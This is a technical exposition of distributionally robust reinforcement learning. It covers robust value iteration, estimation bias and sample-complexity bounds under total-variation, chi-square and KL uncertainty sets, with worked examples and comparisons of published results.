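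The learner completes the backup by discounting the worst-case value and adding the reward. The last column of the table shows the result for a reward of 1 and gamma = 0.9.

| Set, radius 0.2 | Worst probabilities of 10, 6 and 0 | Worst-case mean | Q(s,a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 7.40 | 7.66 |
| TV | 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 5.40 | 5.86 |
| Chi-square | 0.31, 0.48, 0.21 | 6.01 | 6.41 |
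| KL | 0.27, 0.43, 0.30 | 5.25 | 5.72 |

A small example like this is useful for testing code, particularly the factor of 1/2 in the TV distance. A program that treats 0.2 as an L1 radius returns 6.4 instead of 5.4. Such errors are hard to notice in larger experiments. Panaganti and Kalathil define TV with the factor 1/2, so no two distributions are more than 1 apart. But when they tried radii from 0.1 to 1.6 on a grid world with slippery ice, 1.2 won most often. Under their printed definition, all radii from 1 upwards give the same uncertainty set, which suggests that the experiment used a different scale.

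### Why the rounds converge, and how many are needed

Each robust backup multiplies the largest difference between two lists of values by at most gamma, a property called gamma-contraction. This holds whatever the centre of the ball, so backups around the estimate converge to the unique solution of the estimated robust problem. Value iteration starts at zero, and no true value exceeds 1/(1 - gamma), so after T rounds the error in every Q(s,a) is at most

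e = gamma^T / (1 - gamma).

An error in Q matters only if it changes the policy. If every Q(s,a) is within e of its correct value, the greedy action is at most 2e worse than the best one, because the learner may overrate the first by e and underrate the second by e. The loss can recur at every step, so over the whole horizon the greedy policy loses at most

2 × gamma^T / (1 - gamma)^2

relative to the best policy for the estimated set. Panaganti and Kalathil have the same bound with one more factor of gamma. They run at least

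T = log( 8 × gamma / (epsilon × (1 - gamma)^2) ) / log(1/gamma)

rounds, which limits this loss to a quarter of epsilon. For epsilon = 0.1, that is 85 rounds with gamma = 0.9 and 1,352 with gamma = 0.99. The count that Wang and colleagues give for KL sets is slightly higher, at 96 and 1,462. In both cases the number of rounds grows as the effective horizon times a logarithm and does not depend on the number of states.

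Shi and colleagues state a smaller number of rounds, a constant times log(N/(1 - gamma)), which omits the factor of 1/(1 - gamma) that the contraction argument gives. When gamma is close to 1, that number is not enough for every problem. After T rounds starting from zero, Q includes only rewards up to T steps ahead, and a policy may have to give up small rewards now for a large one more than T steps away. The missing factor does not affect their sample sizes, because their guarantee covers any solver whose error on the estimated problem is at most of order (1 - gamma)^2/N, up to logarithms. A programmer can meet that condition by running more rounds or using another method.

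Instead of fixing T in advance, the learner can stop when the values have nearly settled. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, stop once two successive rounds differ by less than

(1 - gamma) × epsilon / (2 × gamma)

in every state. With gamma = 0.9 and epsilon = 0.1, this threshold is 0.0056. They use the same number as the permitted error in each search over lambda. If each worst case is off by at most that much, every round adds an error of at most (1 - gamma) × epsilon/2, and over all rounds these discounted errors add up to at most epsilon/2.

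### What a round costs

A round of ordinary value iteration computes SA expected values, each a sum over S next states, so it takes on the order of S^2 A operations. A robust round takes only slightly more if the program uses the structure of the uncertainty set.

For TV, the adversary takes probability from the next states in order of value, highest first. Every state-action pair uses the same V, so a program can sort V once per round, in about S log S operations, and then find each worst case in a single pass through the probabilities. The same sorted order works for chi-square. Running totals give the mean and variance of the capped values at each possible cap, and a closed formula gives the best cap between two neighbouring values.

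The KL formula requires a short numerical search. Nilim and El Ghaoui repeatedly halve the interval that contains the best value of the single variable, and each trial value takes one pass over the next states. The number of halvings grows only with the logarithm of the required precision, so they conclude that robustness comes "at practically no extra computing cost". Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, similarly reports that sets based on statistical confidence regions increase computation by a factor that is typically logarithmic in the number of states.

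With 1,000 states, 10 actions and gamma = 0.99, a round takes about 10 million multiplications, and 1,352 rounds take about 14 billion, which an ordinary laptop can do in seconds or minutes. Using the estimated model often takes less computation than using the true one, because a row estimated from N samples has at most N non-zero entries. In this example, with 50 samples per pair, at most 50 of the 1,000 entries in each row are non-zero.

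General-purpose optimisation software is much slower. In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) estimate that it needs about A^3 S^3 operations per round in practice for s-rectangular sets, where the actions in a state share one budget. In the example, that is 10^12 operations. Their algorithms need about S^2 A log S operations for weighted L1 sets and S^2 A log A for KL sets, leaving out logarithmic terms for precision. Sets based on a weighted Euclidean distance need more, at S^3 A. The choice of distance can therefore affect the computing time as well as the policy, though the difference is small for the common (s,a)-rectangular sets.

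### Why the estimated worst case is too optimistic

In robust learning, the estimated worst-case expected value of a fixed list V is on average at least as high as the true one, so the learner tends to underestimate how much the adversary can lower it. This bias does not arise in ordinary learning, where the errors in the estimated expected value of V cancel on average.

This is because the worst-case value is a convex function of the distribution at the centre of the ball. Suppose we have two centres and the worst distribution in the ball around each. For TV, chi-square and KL, an equal mixture of the two worst distributions lies within sigma of an equal mixture of the two centres, and it gives the average of the two worst-case values. The worst-case value at the mixed centre is therefore at most that average. The same argument holds for unequal mixtures, with a weighted average.

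Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The estimated distribution varies from one dataset to another, and its average is the simulator's own distribution. Hence

average of the estimated worst case ≥ true worst case.

Taking the maximum over actions adds another upward bias, because it tends to select actions whose estimates happen to be too high. Ordinary value iteration on an estimated model also has this bias.

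In the extreme case, the estimate comes from a single sample and assigns probability 1 to the observed next state. KL and chi-square adversaries cannot add next states, so the ball contains only its centre, and the estimated worst case is the value of the observed state. Averaging many such estimates gives the non-robust mean, which is 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.4 in the example, whatever the radius. *Single-Trajectory Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) demonstrates this for the Cressie-Read family of divergences, which includes chi-square up to a constant factor.

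With a single sample, a TV adversary can still move probability sigma from the observed state to the worst one, so the estimate keeps some robustness. In the example, with radius 0.2, the estimate averages 0.8 × 7.4 = 5.92. This is the worst-case value for R-contamination with R = 0.2, while the correct TV value is 5.4. The next table gives the average estimate for one and two samples at the same radius.

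| Samples per estimate | TV | Chi-square | KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.92 | 7.40 | 7.40 |
| 2 | 5.61 | 6.71 | 6.46 |
| Exact probabilities | 5.40 | 6.01 | 5.25 |

The way a learner groups its samples changes its estimate of the KL worst case. Combining a thousand samples into one estimate gives a value close to 5.25. Making a separate estimate from each sample and averaging them gives about 7.4, and more samples only bring the average closer to that wrong value.

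Much of the bias under KL and chi-square comes from bad outcomes that are missing from the data. With ten samples, the state worth 0 has a 35 per cent chance of never appearing. The worst case estimated under KL or chi-square is then at least 6, however large the radius. A TV adversary can still assign probability to that state, because the learner knows the full list of states.

For the plug-in method, the bias is usually small compared with the random error. In the KL example it is roughly 2/N for large N. With 100 samples that is 0.02, while the estimate's standard error is about 0.42. Wang proves that the TV bias is never more than

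(max V - min V) / (4 × √N),

whatever the number of states. This is 0.25 for 100 samples in the example, but the actual bias is far smaller, because the TV formula is linear in the probabilities as long as the estimated probability of the best state stays above 0.2. Wang also shows that the rate 1/√N cannot be improved in general. With two equally likely next states worth 0 and 1 and a radius of 1/2, the true worst case is 0, and the average estimate from 100 samples is about 0.020, close to the limit of 0.025.

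Known bounds for KL are much weaker when some outcomes are rare. *Sample Complexity of Variance-reduced Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) bounds the bias by a term that falls as 1/N but grows as 1/p-min^3, where p-min is the smallest probability in the support of the transitions or of the paper's random rewards. The bound has a constant in the thousands and requires a radius below p-min/24. It shows how the bias scales but is little help in estimating its size in a given problem.

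No estimate computed from a single sample can be unbiased in general, because its average is a linear function of the probabilities and the worst-case value usually is not. In Wang's two-state example, the worst-case value is 0 if the process always moves to the state worth 0, and 1/2 if it always moves to the state worth 1. A linear function with these values would equal 1/4 when the two moves are equally likely, but the correct value is 0. R-contamination is an exception because its worst-case value is linear in the probabilities, so one sample is enough for an unbiased estimate. For KL sets, *A Finite Sample Complexity Bound for Distributionally Robust Q-learning* (2023) obtains unbiased estimates by combining batches of random size. This correction matters most for methods that learn from small batches without storing a model.

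## Sample size for discounted reward with total-variation sets

With total variation (TV) sets and discounted reward, theorists know how the number of samples must grow, up to constants and logarithms. Shi and colleagues proved that the sample complexity is

S A / ((1 - gamma)^2 epsilon^2) × min{ 1/(1 - gamma), 1/sigma }.

When sigma is below 1 - gamma, the minimum is 1/(1 - gamma), and the formula gives the same rate as ordinary learning, S A / ((1 - gamma)^3 epsilon^2). For larger sigma, the required number of samples falls in proportion to 1/sigma, so robust learning needs fewer samples than ordinary learning. This is because a strong TV adversary evens out the values of different states, and values that differ less are easier to estimate.

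### The rate, its conditions and an example

The result consists of an upper bound for the plug-in method and a lower bound for every method. The upper bound holds with probability at least 1 - delta if the number of samples per state-action pair is at least

N = C × log( S A N / ((1 - gamma) delta) ) / ( (1 - gamma)^2 × max{1 - gamma, sigma} × epsilon^2 ),

where C is a constant. It applies to gamma of at least 1/4, every sigma between 0 and 1, and epsilon up to √(1/max{1 - gamma, sigma}). The lower bound has the same form without the logarithm. It applies to gamma of at least 1/2, sigma up to 1 - c and epsilon up to c/(256 × (1 - gamma)), where c is a small constant, at most 1/8. Chen and colleagues restate both bounds unchanged in their monograph of November 2026.

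For a problem with 100 states, 10 actions, gamma = 0.99 and epsilon = 1, N is 10,000 divided by the larger of 0.01 and sigma, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Sigma | Samples per pair | Total samples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary learning) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 100,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 20,000 | 20,000,000 |

An epsilon of 1 satisfies the upper bound's condition at all these radii, since the limit is 10 for the first two rows, 3.2 for the third and 1.4 for the last. It does not satisfy the lower bound's condition, whose limit is at most 0.049 at gamma = 0.99. This restriction matters little here, because a direct calculation on the hard problems described below gives counts of a similar size at epsilon = 1.

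The constants matter much more. The last inequality in the proof of the upper bound contains a factor of 1,508 in the error, which is squared to more than two million in N. Taken literally, the bound would require about 2 × 10^13 samples per pair at sigma = 0.1 for 95 per cent confidence. The constant in the lower bound is about 1/100,000. As in ordinary learning, the rate can therefore be used to predict how the number of samples scales, but not how many are needed.

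Shi and colleagues extend the rate to a fixed dataset that covers every state-action pair. The factor SA becomes 1/mu-min, where mu-min is the probability that a sample in the dataset comes from the rarest pair. With equal coverage, 1/mu-min equals SA. If the rarest of the 1,000 pairs in the example supplies one sample in 100,000 instead of one in 1,000, the dataset has to be 100 times larger.

### How the extra factor of S disappeared

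Earlier bounds were far higher. In 2022 Panaganti and Kalathil proved that

S^2 A / ((1 - gamma)^4 epsilon^2)

samples are enough, and Yang, Zhang and Zhang obtained the same expression divided by sigma^2. In the example, Panaganti and Kalathil's bound gives 10^10 samples per pair at any radius, and the other gives 10^12 at sigma = 0.1. Yang, Zhang and Zhang also had the best lower bound, which at sigma = 0.1 comes to only 100 samples per pair. With a gap that wide, nobody could say whether robustness made learning harder or easier.

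The second factor of S came from how the proof handled the dependence between the estimated values and the samples. The learner estimates the transition probabilities and then computes a list of values V from those estimates. Standard inequalities bound the error of an estimated average of V only if V is fixed before the samples are drawn. Panaganti and Kalathil therefore bounded the error for every possible V at once. Since V contains S numbers, a grid with k levels for each number has k^S points, and the bound has to hold at all of them. The required sample size grows with the logarithm of the number of points, which is S × log k. They wrote that it was unclear whether the extra factor was fundamental to the problem.

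Shi and colleagues removed the extra factor of S with a leave-one-out argument, a technique already used in ordinary learning. For each state s, they consider an altered model in which the estimated transitions from s always lead back to s and every action in s gives the same reward u. This model does not depend on the samples drawn from s. For one particular u, its best robust values equal those of the learner's estimated model in every state. That u depends on the samples from s, but it is a single number, so the bound only has to hold on a grid of values for u. The logarithm of the grid's size grows with log N and log(1/(1 - gamma)) and is no longer multiplied by S.

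Clavier, Le Pennec and Geist (2024), in *Towards Minimax Optimality of Model-based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also proved bounds linear in S for a family of distances that includes TV. Their general bound is S A / ((1 - gamma)^4 epsilon^2), or 10^8 samples per pair in the example. For sufficiently small radii, they reduced the power of the horizon from four to three, as in ordinary learning. Improving the bound at larger radii requires a proof that uses the adversary's effect on the values.

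### Why a larger radius narrows the range of values

Let V be the robust value of any policy, with largest entry Vmax and smallest entry Vmin. The span is Vmax - Vmin. Without an adversary, the span can be as large as 1/(1 - gamma), for instance when one state gives a reward of 1 forever and another gives no reward.

From any state-action pair, a TV adversary may take probability sigma from the next states that the simulator would choose and give it to the state with value Vmin. The remaining 1 - sigma goes to states worth at most Vmax. The adversary's best move is at least as harmful as this one, so the worst-case expected next value is at most

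(1 - sigma) × Vmax + sigma × Vmin.

The reward is at most 1, so the best state satisfies

Vmax ≤ 1 + gamma × (1 - sigma) × Vmax + gamma × sigma × Vmin.

Solving for Vmax and subtracting Vmin gives

Vmax - Vmin ≤ (1 - (1 - gamma) × Vmin) / (1 - gamma + gamma × sigma) ≤ 1 / (1 - gamma + gamma × sigma).

At gamma = 0.99, the limit on the span is 100 for sigma = 0, 50 for sigma = 0.01, 9.2 for sigma = 0.1 and 2.0 for sigma = 0.5. The span equals this limit in the earlier example of a machine that never fails in the simulator. At sigma = 0.01, the working machine is worth 50 and a scrapped machine is worth 0.

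At each step, the adversary sends the process to the worst state with probability sigma, after which the starting state no longer matters. Differences between starting states therefore last for about 1/sigma or 1/(1 - gamma) steps, whichever is shorter. The values themselves can still be large. If every state gives a reward of 1, every state has value 1/(1 - gamma) at any radius, which is 100 when gamma = 0.99. An error in the estimated value of the worst state also persists because the process keeps returning there, so the rate still contains 1/(1 - gamma)^2 when sigma is large.

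The derivation never uses the simulator's probabilities, so the limit also applies to the learner's estimated model. It does require that the adversary can reach the worst state from every state. This can fail if the modeller forbids next states outside the simulator's support. For example, if the simulator contains two rooms with no door between them, and the reward per step is 1 in one room and 0 in the other, the span is 100 at every radius. Letting the adversary move a robot across a room in one step can make TV policies needlessly cautious, but it also means they can be learned from fewer samples.

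### From the span to the upper bound

The proof has to bound the error of a single backup and then find how such errors accumulate. By the duality formula for TV sets, the worst case for a fixed list V is the maximum over alpha of

E[min(V, alpha)] - sigma × (alpha - min V).

The term with sigma is the same whether the ball surrounds the true probabilities or the estimated ones. The two worst cases therefore differ by no more than the largest difference, over all alpha, between the true and the estimated mean of min(V, alpha). So the learner faces the same kind of error as in ordinary learning, the error of an estimated average. Chen and colleagues make the same point when they describe the TV error as approximately linear in the error of the estimated probabilities. Bernstein's inequality, a standard bound that takes variance into account, puts its size at about

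√(Var(V)/N),

plus a smaller term of order 1/((1 - gamma) × N). Var(V) is the variance of the next-state value under the simulator's probabilities.

Every later backup passes this error on, discounted by gamma. The total error in a state's value is therefore at most the discounted sum of the one-step errors along a trajectory that follows a worst-case model. That model depends on whether the learner's estimate is too high or too low, so Shi and colleagues bound overestimates and underestimates separately.

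The crude calculation from ordinary learning, which assumes the largest possible variance at every step, would here use a variance of order span^2. The total error would then be about span/((1 - gamma) × √N), and the requirement would be

N = span^2 / ((1 - gamma)^2 epsilon^2).

In the example, a span of about 10 gives 1,000,000 samples per pair, so a radius of 0.1 would require no fewer samples than ordinary learning.

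The variance can't be that large at every step, however. Let W = V - Vmin, which lies between 0 and the span. Subtracting Vmin from the Bellman equation gives

W(s) = r' + gamma × E[W(next state)],

where r' is the reward minus (1 - gamma) × Vmin and so lies between -1 and 1. The variance of the next value is E[W^2] - (E[W])^2. Replacing E[W] by (W(s) - r')/gamma shows that

variance at s ≤ E[W(next state)^2] - W(s)^2/gamma + 2 × span/gamma^2.

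Now multiply the variance at step t by gamma^t and add up over the whole trajectory. The expected square at each step cancels against the subtracted square at the following step. What remains is at most

2 × span / (gamma^2 × (1 - gamma)).

Spread over a horizon of 1/(1 - gamma) steps, the variance per step is of order span instead of span^2. The total error is then about √(span/N)/(1 - gamma), and setting it equal to epsilon gives

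N = span / ((1 - gamma)^2 epsilon^2).

The calculation above adds up variances under a worst-case model, but the samples come from the simulator, so the one-step error depends on the variance under P0. For two distributions within TV distance sigma, Shi and colleagues bound the difference between the variances by 2 × sigma × span^2. The span is at most 1/(gamma × sigma), so this difference is at most 2 × span/gamma, which is again of order span. A larger radius lets the worst-case model move further from the simulator, but it also reduces the span enough to compensate.

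Replacing the span with its upper bound, which is within a constant factor of min{1/(1 - gamma), 1/sigma}, gives the rate at the start of the section. The condition on epsilon comes from the smaller term in Bernstein's inequality. Accumulated over the horizon, this term is of order 1/((1 - gamma)^2 × N), and the proof requires N to exceed about 1/(1 - gamma)^2 to control it. At the largest permitted epsilon, the formula gives this value of N, which is 10,000 samples per pair in the example. A learner who would accept a larger error can still draw that many.

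### Two problems that too few samples cannot tell apart

To show that no method can do better, Shi and colleagues constructed two problems that look almost alike in the data but have different best policies. Only two states matter:

- State 1 pays 1 at every step, and the simulator keeps the process there forever.
- State 0 pays nothing and offers two actions. The better action moves the process to state 1 with probability p, and the worse one does so with a slightly lower probability q. Otherwise the process stays in state 0.

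The process starts in state 0, and the problems differ only in which of the two actions is better. The uncertain transitions start from the unrewarded state, whereas in the hard examples for ordinary learning they start from a rewarding state, as with the machine that earns money until it fails. The adversary pushes the process towards low-value states, so it keeps returning the process to the unrewarded state, where the learner is unsure which action is better.

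With radius sigma, the adversary lowers the chance of leaving state 0 from p to p - sigma and throws the process out of state 1 with probability sigma. Solving the two Bellman equations gives the robust value of state 0 under the better action:

V(0) = gamma × (p - sigma) / ( (1 - gamma) × (1 - gamma + gamma × p) ).

Shi and colleagues set p slightly above max{1 - gamma, sigma}. When sigma is the larger of the two, the adversary cancels most of the chance of leaving state 0, and a small change in p makes a large relative difference to what is left. Replacing p by q lowers the value by an amount of order

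(p - q) / ( (1 - gamma) × max{1 - gamma, sigma} ).

For a loss of order epsilon, the difference p - q must therefore be of order (1 - gamma) × max{1 - gamma, sigma} × epsilon. An estimate of p from N samples has a standard error of √(p(1 - p)/N). To detect the difference, a learner needs N of order p/(p - q)^2, which is

1 / ( (1 - gamma)^2 × max{1 - gamma, sigma} × epsilon^2 ).

For gamma = 0.99, sigma = 0.1, p = 0.11 and q = 0.1074, the robust value of state 0 is 8.33 under the better action and 6.30 under the worse one. A policy that mixes them evenly loses 1, so a policy within 1 of the best must choose the better action more than half the time, and the learner has to identify that action. The best rule is to choose the action that reached state 1 more often in the samples. With about 38,000 samples of each action, this rule still picks the wrong one one time in eight. The same calculation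 gives about 150,000 samples for sigma = 0.01 with p = 0.011, and about 4,400 for sigma = 0.5 with p = 0.55. These counts are 15 to 38 per cent of those in the table.

The proof turns this reasoning into a statement about all methods. Suppose a method returned an epsilon-optimal policy with probability above 7/8 in both problems. Anyone could then identify the problem by looking at which action the policy prefers in state 0. But a standard result on hypothesis testing says that any such test has an error probability, in at least one of the problems, of at least

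(1/4) × exp(-N × D),

where D is the sum over the two actions of the KL divergences between their next-state distributions in the two problems. Each divergence is at most of order (p - q)^2/p. If N is below a small constant times the rate, the error probability is at least 1/8, which contradicts the supposition. The argument needs sigma to stay away from 1, because p has to exceed sigma, and the outcome of an action with p close to 1 has almost no variance.

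The factor SA in this bound comes from the sampling scheme, which draws the same number of samples from every state-action pair. Only state 0 provides useful information, and a learner who knew that could sample only there. Lower bounds for learners that choose where to sample usually hide the informative action among many similar ones. Shi and colleagues did not need this step because they count samples only for the scheme that samples every pair equally.

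### What "easier than ordinary learning" means

According to the abstract of the published version by Shi and colleagues, the sample complexity under TV is "always smaller than that of standard MDPs". More exactly, it has the same order up to sigma = 1 - gamma and is smaller by a factor of sigma/(1 - gamma) at larger radii. In the example, the factor is 10 at a radius of 0.1 and 50 at a radius of 0.5. This saving is specific to discounted reward with TV sets. For chi-square sets, the same paper shows that robustness can increase the number of samples needed. For long-run average reward, *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves a rate with an additional term when the permitted error is small.

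The comparison is between the hardest problem for robust learning and the hardest problem for ordinary learning, which are different problems. Some individual problems become much easier in robust learning. For example, a machine earns 1 a day and fails with probability 0.01, again with gamma = 0.99. In ordinary learning, an error of 0.0004 in the failure probability changes the machine's value by 1, and an estimate with a standard error that small takes about 62,000 samples. At a TV radius of 0.1, the adversary adds 0.1 to the failure probability, so the simulator's 0.01 has little effect on the value. It then takes an error of 0.014 to change the value by 1, and about 50 samples are enough.

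Other problems need more samples when robustness is required. In the pair of problems above with sigma = 0.1, the ordinary values of the two actions are 91.6 and 91.4. Every policy is therefore within 1 of the best, so an ordinary learner needs no samples, while a robust learner needs tens of thousands. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the existing number of samples for a particular problem will still be enough after a robustness requirement is added.

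The meaning of epsilon also changes with the radius. At sigma = 0.5, the values of the best and worst states differ by at most 2, so an error of 1 is half the range. If the modeller instead sets epsilon to 1 per cent of the largest possible span, taken as min{1/(1 - gamma), 1/sigma}, the requirement rises with the radius, from 1 million samples per pair at sigma = 0.01 to 10 million at 0.1 and 50 million at 0.5. Neither choice of epsilon suits every purpose, since the average level of the values can differ between policies by far more than the span. But the reduction in samples shown in the table depends on keeping epsilon fixed in units of reward.

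The learning objective changes with the radius. A policy that is nearly optimal for sigma = 0.5 guards against an adversary that can reset the process every second step, so rewards more than a few steps away have little influence on its actions. A modeller who increased the radius to save samples would therefore solve a different problem from the intended one. However, because the required sample size never rises with sigma at a fixed epsilon, a dataset large enough for the smallest plausible radius is also large enough, up to constants, for all larger ones.

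The theorem also assumes the same radius at every state-action pair, which may not suit a modeller who has tested some transitions on the real system and only guessed at others. If the radii differ, the derivation of the span still works with the smallest of them, but the bound on the variance mismatch involves the largest. Suppose one pair has radius 0 and the rest have radius 0.1, with gamma = 0.99. The limit on the span returns to 100, and the mismatch can be as large as 2 × 0.1 × 100^2 = 2,000, which is 20 times that limit. The proof then no longer shows that robust learning needs as few samples as ordinary learning, let alone fewer. Panaganti and Kalathil's weaker bound avoids this problem, because it does not depend on the radius and its proof treats each pair separately. A modeller can recover the faster rate by using the largest radius everywhere. The new set contains every model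 in the original one, but the policy then also guards against errors in transitions that the tests have shown to be accurate.

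## Sample size for discounted reward with chi-square and KL sets

With chi-square and Kullback-Leibler (KL) sets, robustness usually increases the number of samples a learner needs, whereas with total variation (TV) sets it leaves the worst-case number unchanged or reduces it. At moderate chi-square and KL radii, the number of samples grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon instead of the third, and a larger radius raises it further. Under KL, it can also depend on p-min, the smallest non-zero transition probability in P0. But once the KL radius reaches log(1/p-min), the adversary can pick the worst possible next state with certainty, and a learner needs very few samples.

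### The chi-square bounds

In the April 2024 version of their paper, Shi and colleagues proved that the plug-in method needs at most

S A (1 + sigma) / ((1 - gamma)^4 epsilon^2)

samples for a chi-square set of any radius, up to constants and logarithms. Their lower bound was the ordinary rate for sigma below about 1 - gamma, and above that

S A sigma / ( min{1, (1 - gamma)^4 (1 + sigma)^4} epsilon^2 ).

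The two bounds agree when sigma is around 1, which was enough to show that robust learning can require more samples than ordinary learning by a factor of the effective horizon. At other radii the bounds are far apart. As sigma approaches 0, the problem becomes ordinary learning, but the upper bound still grows with the fourth power of the effective horizon. As sigma increases from 1 to the effective horizon, the lower bound mostly falls, so learning with very large uncertainty sets might still have needed few samples.

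Chen and colleagues give sharper versions of both bounds, which they credit to Shi and colleagues. The plug-in method succeeds with

S A / ((1 - gamma)^3 epsilon^2) × ( 1 + max{√sigma, sigma} / (1 - gamma) )

samples, and no method can manage with fewer than

S A / ((1 - gamma)^3 epsilon^2) × ( 1 + sigma / (1 - gamma) ).

The upper bound holds for gamma of at least 1/4 and epsilon up to 1/(1 - gamma), which covers every meaningful epsilon. The lower bound holds for gamma of at least 3/4 and epsilon up to a small constant times 1/(1 - gamma). The next table gives all four bounds as multiples of the ordinary rate for gamma = 0.99, ignoring constants and logarithms.

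| Sigma | Enough, 2024 | Necessary, 2024 | Enough, sharper | Necessary, sharper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 1 | 11 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 125 | 10 | 51 | 26 |
| 1 | 200 | 6 | 101 | 101 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 0.07 | 1,001 | 1,001 |

The sharper bounds match up to sigma = (1 - gamma)^2, where the adversary is too weak to affect the rate. They match again from about sigma = 1 upwards, where the cost is

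S A sigma / ((1 - gamma)^4 epsilon^2).

In between, the ratio of the two bounds grows as √sigma/(1 - gamma) until sigma reaches 1 - gamma, then shrinks as 1/√sigma, so it is never more than about 1/√(1 - gamma), or 10 in the example. The lower bound also rules out learning from few samples at large radii, at least for a learner who knows nothing else about P0.

### Where the fourth power of the horizon comes from

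By the dual formula, the chi-square worst case is the mean of the capped values minus √(sigma × their variance). The error in the estimated mean is the same as in ordinary learning. The square root term requires extra samples because the error in an estimated standard deviation does not shrink with the variance.

Suppose the next state is worth 0 with probability x and D otherwise. The standard deviation of its value is D × √(x(1 - x)). An estimate of x from N samples has a standard error of √(x(1 - x)/N), which changes the standard deviation by about

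D × (1 - 2x) / (2√N).

For small x this is D/(2√N), no matter how rare the bad outcome is. Each robust backup can therefore have an error of order √sigma × D/√N.

The bound on total variance removes one factor of the horizon from the sample size in ordinary learning, but it does not apply to errors in the standard deviation. These errors can be full size at every step, and they add up to about √sigma × D/((1 - gamma) × √N) over the horizon. The range of values, D, does not shrink as the radius grows, as it does under TV. A chi-square adversary cannot add transitions, so a state that gives reward 1 forever has value 1/(1 - gamma) at any radius, and D can be that large. Setting the total error equal to epsilon then gives N = sigma/((1 - gamma)^4 epsilon^2).

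The effect can be large for a machine that almost never fails. One example is a machine that earns 1 a day and fails for good with probability 0.00001 each day, with gamma = 0.99. Estimating its ordinary value with a standard error of 1 takes about 1,000 samples. At a chi-square radius of 0.1, the adversary can raise the failure probability a hundredfold, to 0.00101, and any error in the estimated probability grows by a factor of 51. Estimating the robust value to the same precision then takes about 1.7 million samples. By comparison, the ordinary value is hardest to estimate for a machine that fails with probability 0.0033, and that takes about 104,000 samples. With only 1,000 samples of the more reliable machine, a learner has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no failure, in which case it would estimate the robust value at 100 instead of the correct 91.

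The √sigma in the upper bound can arise from another step. As with TV, a proof has to compare the variances of V under P0 and under the worst-case model. A chi-square adversary can change the mean of any quantity by at most √(sigma × its variance). For the squared deviation of V, this allows a difference of order √sigma × D^2, which leads to √sigma/((1 - gamma)^4 epsilon^2) samples. That estimate is crude when the variance of V is small. The squared deviation never exceeds D^2, so its variance is at most D^2 × Var(V), and using this bound would replace √sigma by sigma at small radii. The calculation suggests that the lower bound is the true rate for sigma between (1 - gamma)^2 and 1, but it is not a full proof, and Chen and colleagues leave the gap open.

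### KL bounds from 2022 to 2026

The early bounds for KL sets were exponential in the horizon. Wang and colleagues list them. In 2022 Panaganti and Kalathil proved that

S^2 A exp(1/(1 - gamma)) / ((1 - gamma)^4 epsilon^2)

samples are enough, and Xu and colleagues later removed one factor of S for problems with a fixed number of steps but kept the exponential. A likely source of the exponential is the dual formula, which contains the logarithm of the mean of exp(-V/lambda). Since V can be as large as 1/(1 - gamma), that mean can be exponentially small in the horizon, and the logarithm then turns a tiny error into a large one.

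Later proofs avoided the exponential by using p-min, a lower bound on the probability of every possible next state. With somewhat more than 1/p-min samples, a learner can estimate all these probabilities to within a fixed percentage, and no worst-case probability can exceed 1/p-min times the nominal one. Yang, Zhang and Zhang obtained a bound with factors of S^2 and 1/p-min^2. Laixi Shi and Yuejie Chi reduced these to S and 1/(p-min × sigma), and in 2025 Li, Wang and Si removed the sigma with a bound that also covers s-rectangular sets. The table shows each bound for S = 100, gamma = 0.99, p-min = 0.05, sigma = 0.25 and epsilon = 1, without constants and logarithms.

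| Bound | Formula divided by S A / epsilon^2 | Samples per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Panaganti and Kalathil | S exp(1/(1 - gamma)) / (1 - gamma)^4 | 3 × 10^53 |
| Yang, Zhang and Zhang | S / (p-min^2 (1 - gamma)^4) | 4 × 10^12 |
| Shi and Chi | 1 / (p-min sigma (1 - gamma)^4) | 8 × 10^9 |
| Li, Wang and Si | 1 / (p-min (1 - gamma)^4) | 2 × 10^9 |
| Wang and colleagues | see below | 7 × 10^7 |
| Ordinary learning | 1 / (1 - gamma)^3 | 1 × 10^6 |

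As sigma approaches 0, the robust problem becomes the ordinary one, but Shi and Chi's bound grows without limit and the other earlier bounds stay far above the ordinary rate. The November 2026 bound of Wang and colleagues is the first for KL sets to fall to the ordinary rate, which it does once sigma is below both (1 - gamma)^2 and p-min.

### The KL bounds by radius

For sigma up to 1, Wang and colleagues prove that the plug-in method needs at most the ordinary rate multiplied by

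min{ exp(2 sigma/p-min), 1 + 2√sigma/p-min, 2/p-min } + √sigma/(1 - gamma).

For sigma between 1 and log(1/p-min), the multiplier is

1/p-min + e^sigma/(1 - gamma).

The two terms reflect two parts of the error in a single backup. Let h be the ratio of each next state's worst-case probability to its nominal one. When the learner's estimate of P0 is slightly wrong, the KL worst case is off by about lambda × √(Var(h)/N), where lambda is the best penalty in the dual formula. For sigma above 1, Wang and colleagues show that lambda × √Var(h) is at most

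√(2/p-min) × √(variance of V under the worst-case model) + √(8 e^sigma) × span of V.

The limit on total variance applies to the first part, which contributes 1/(p-min × (1 - gamma)^3) to the sample size. It does not reduce the second part, which can have its full size at every step and contributes e^sigma/(1 - gamma)^4. The variance in the first part is already taken under the worst-case model, so the proof does not need to convert it between models.

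Their lower bound for sigma between 1 - gamma and log(1/p-min) is the ordinary rate multiplied by

max{ 1, sigma e^sigma/(1 - gamma), sigma^2 (1 - gamma)/p-min }.

When sigma is below 1 - gamma, the lower bound is Shi and Chi's, which equals the ordinary rate. The table below gives the multipliers for gamma = 0.99 and p-min = 0.05. Its last column uses the form sigma × e^sigma/(1 + sigma) from the proof, because the theorem treats the difference as a logarithm.

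| Sigma | Enough (multiple of ordinary rate) | Necessary (multiple of ordinary rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 11.5 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 71 | 26 |
| 1 | 140 | 136 |
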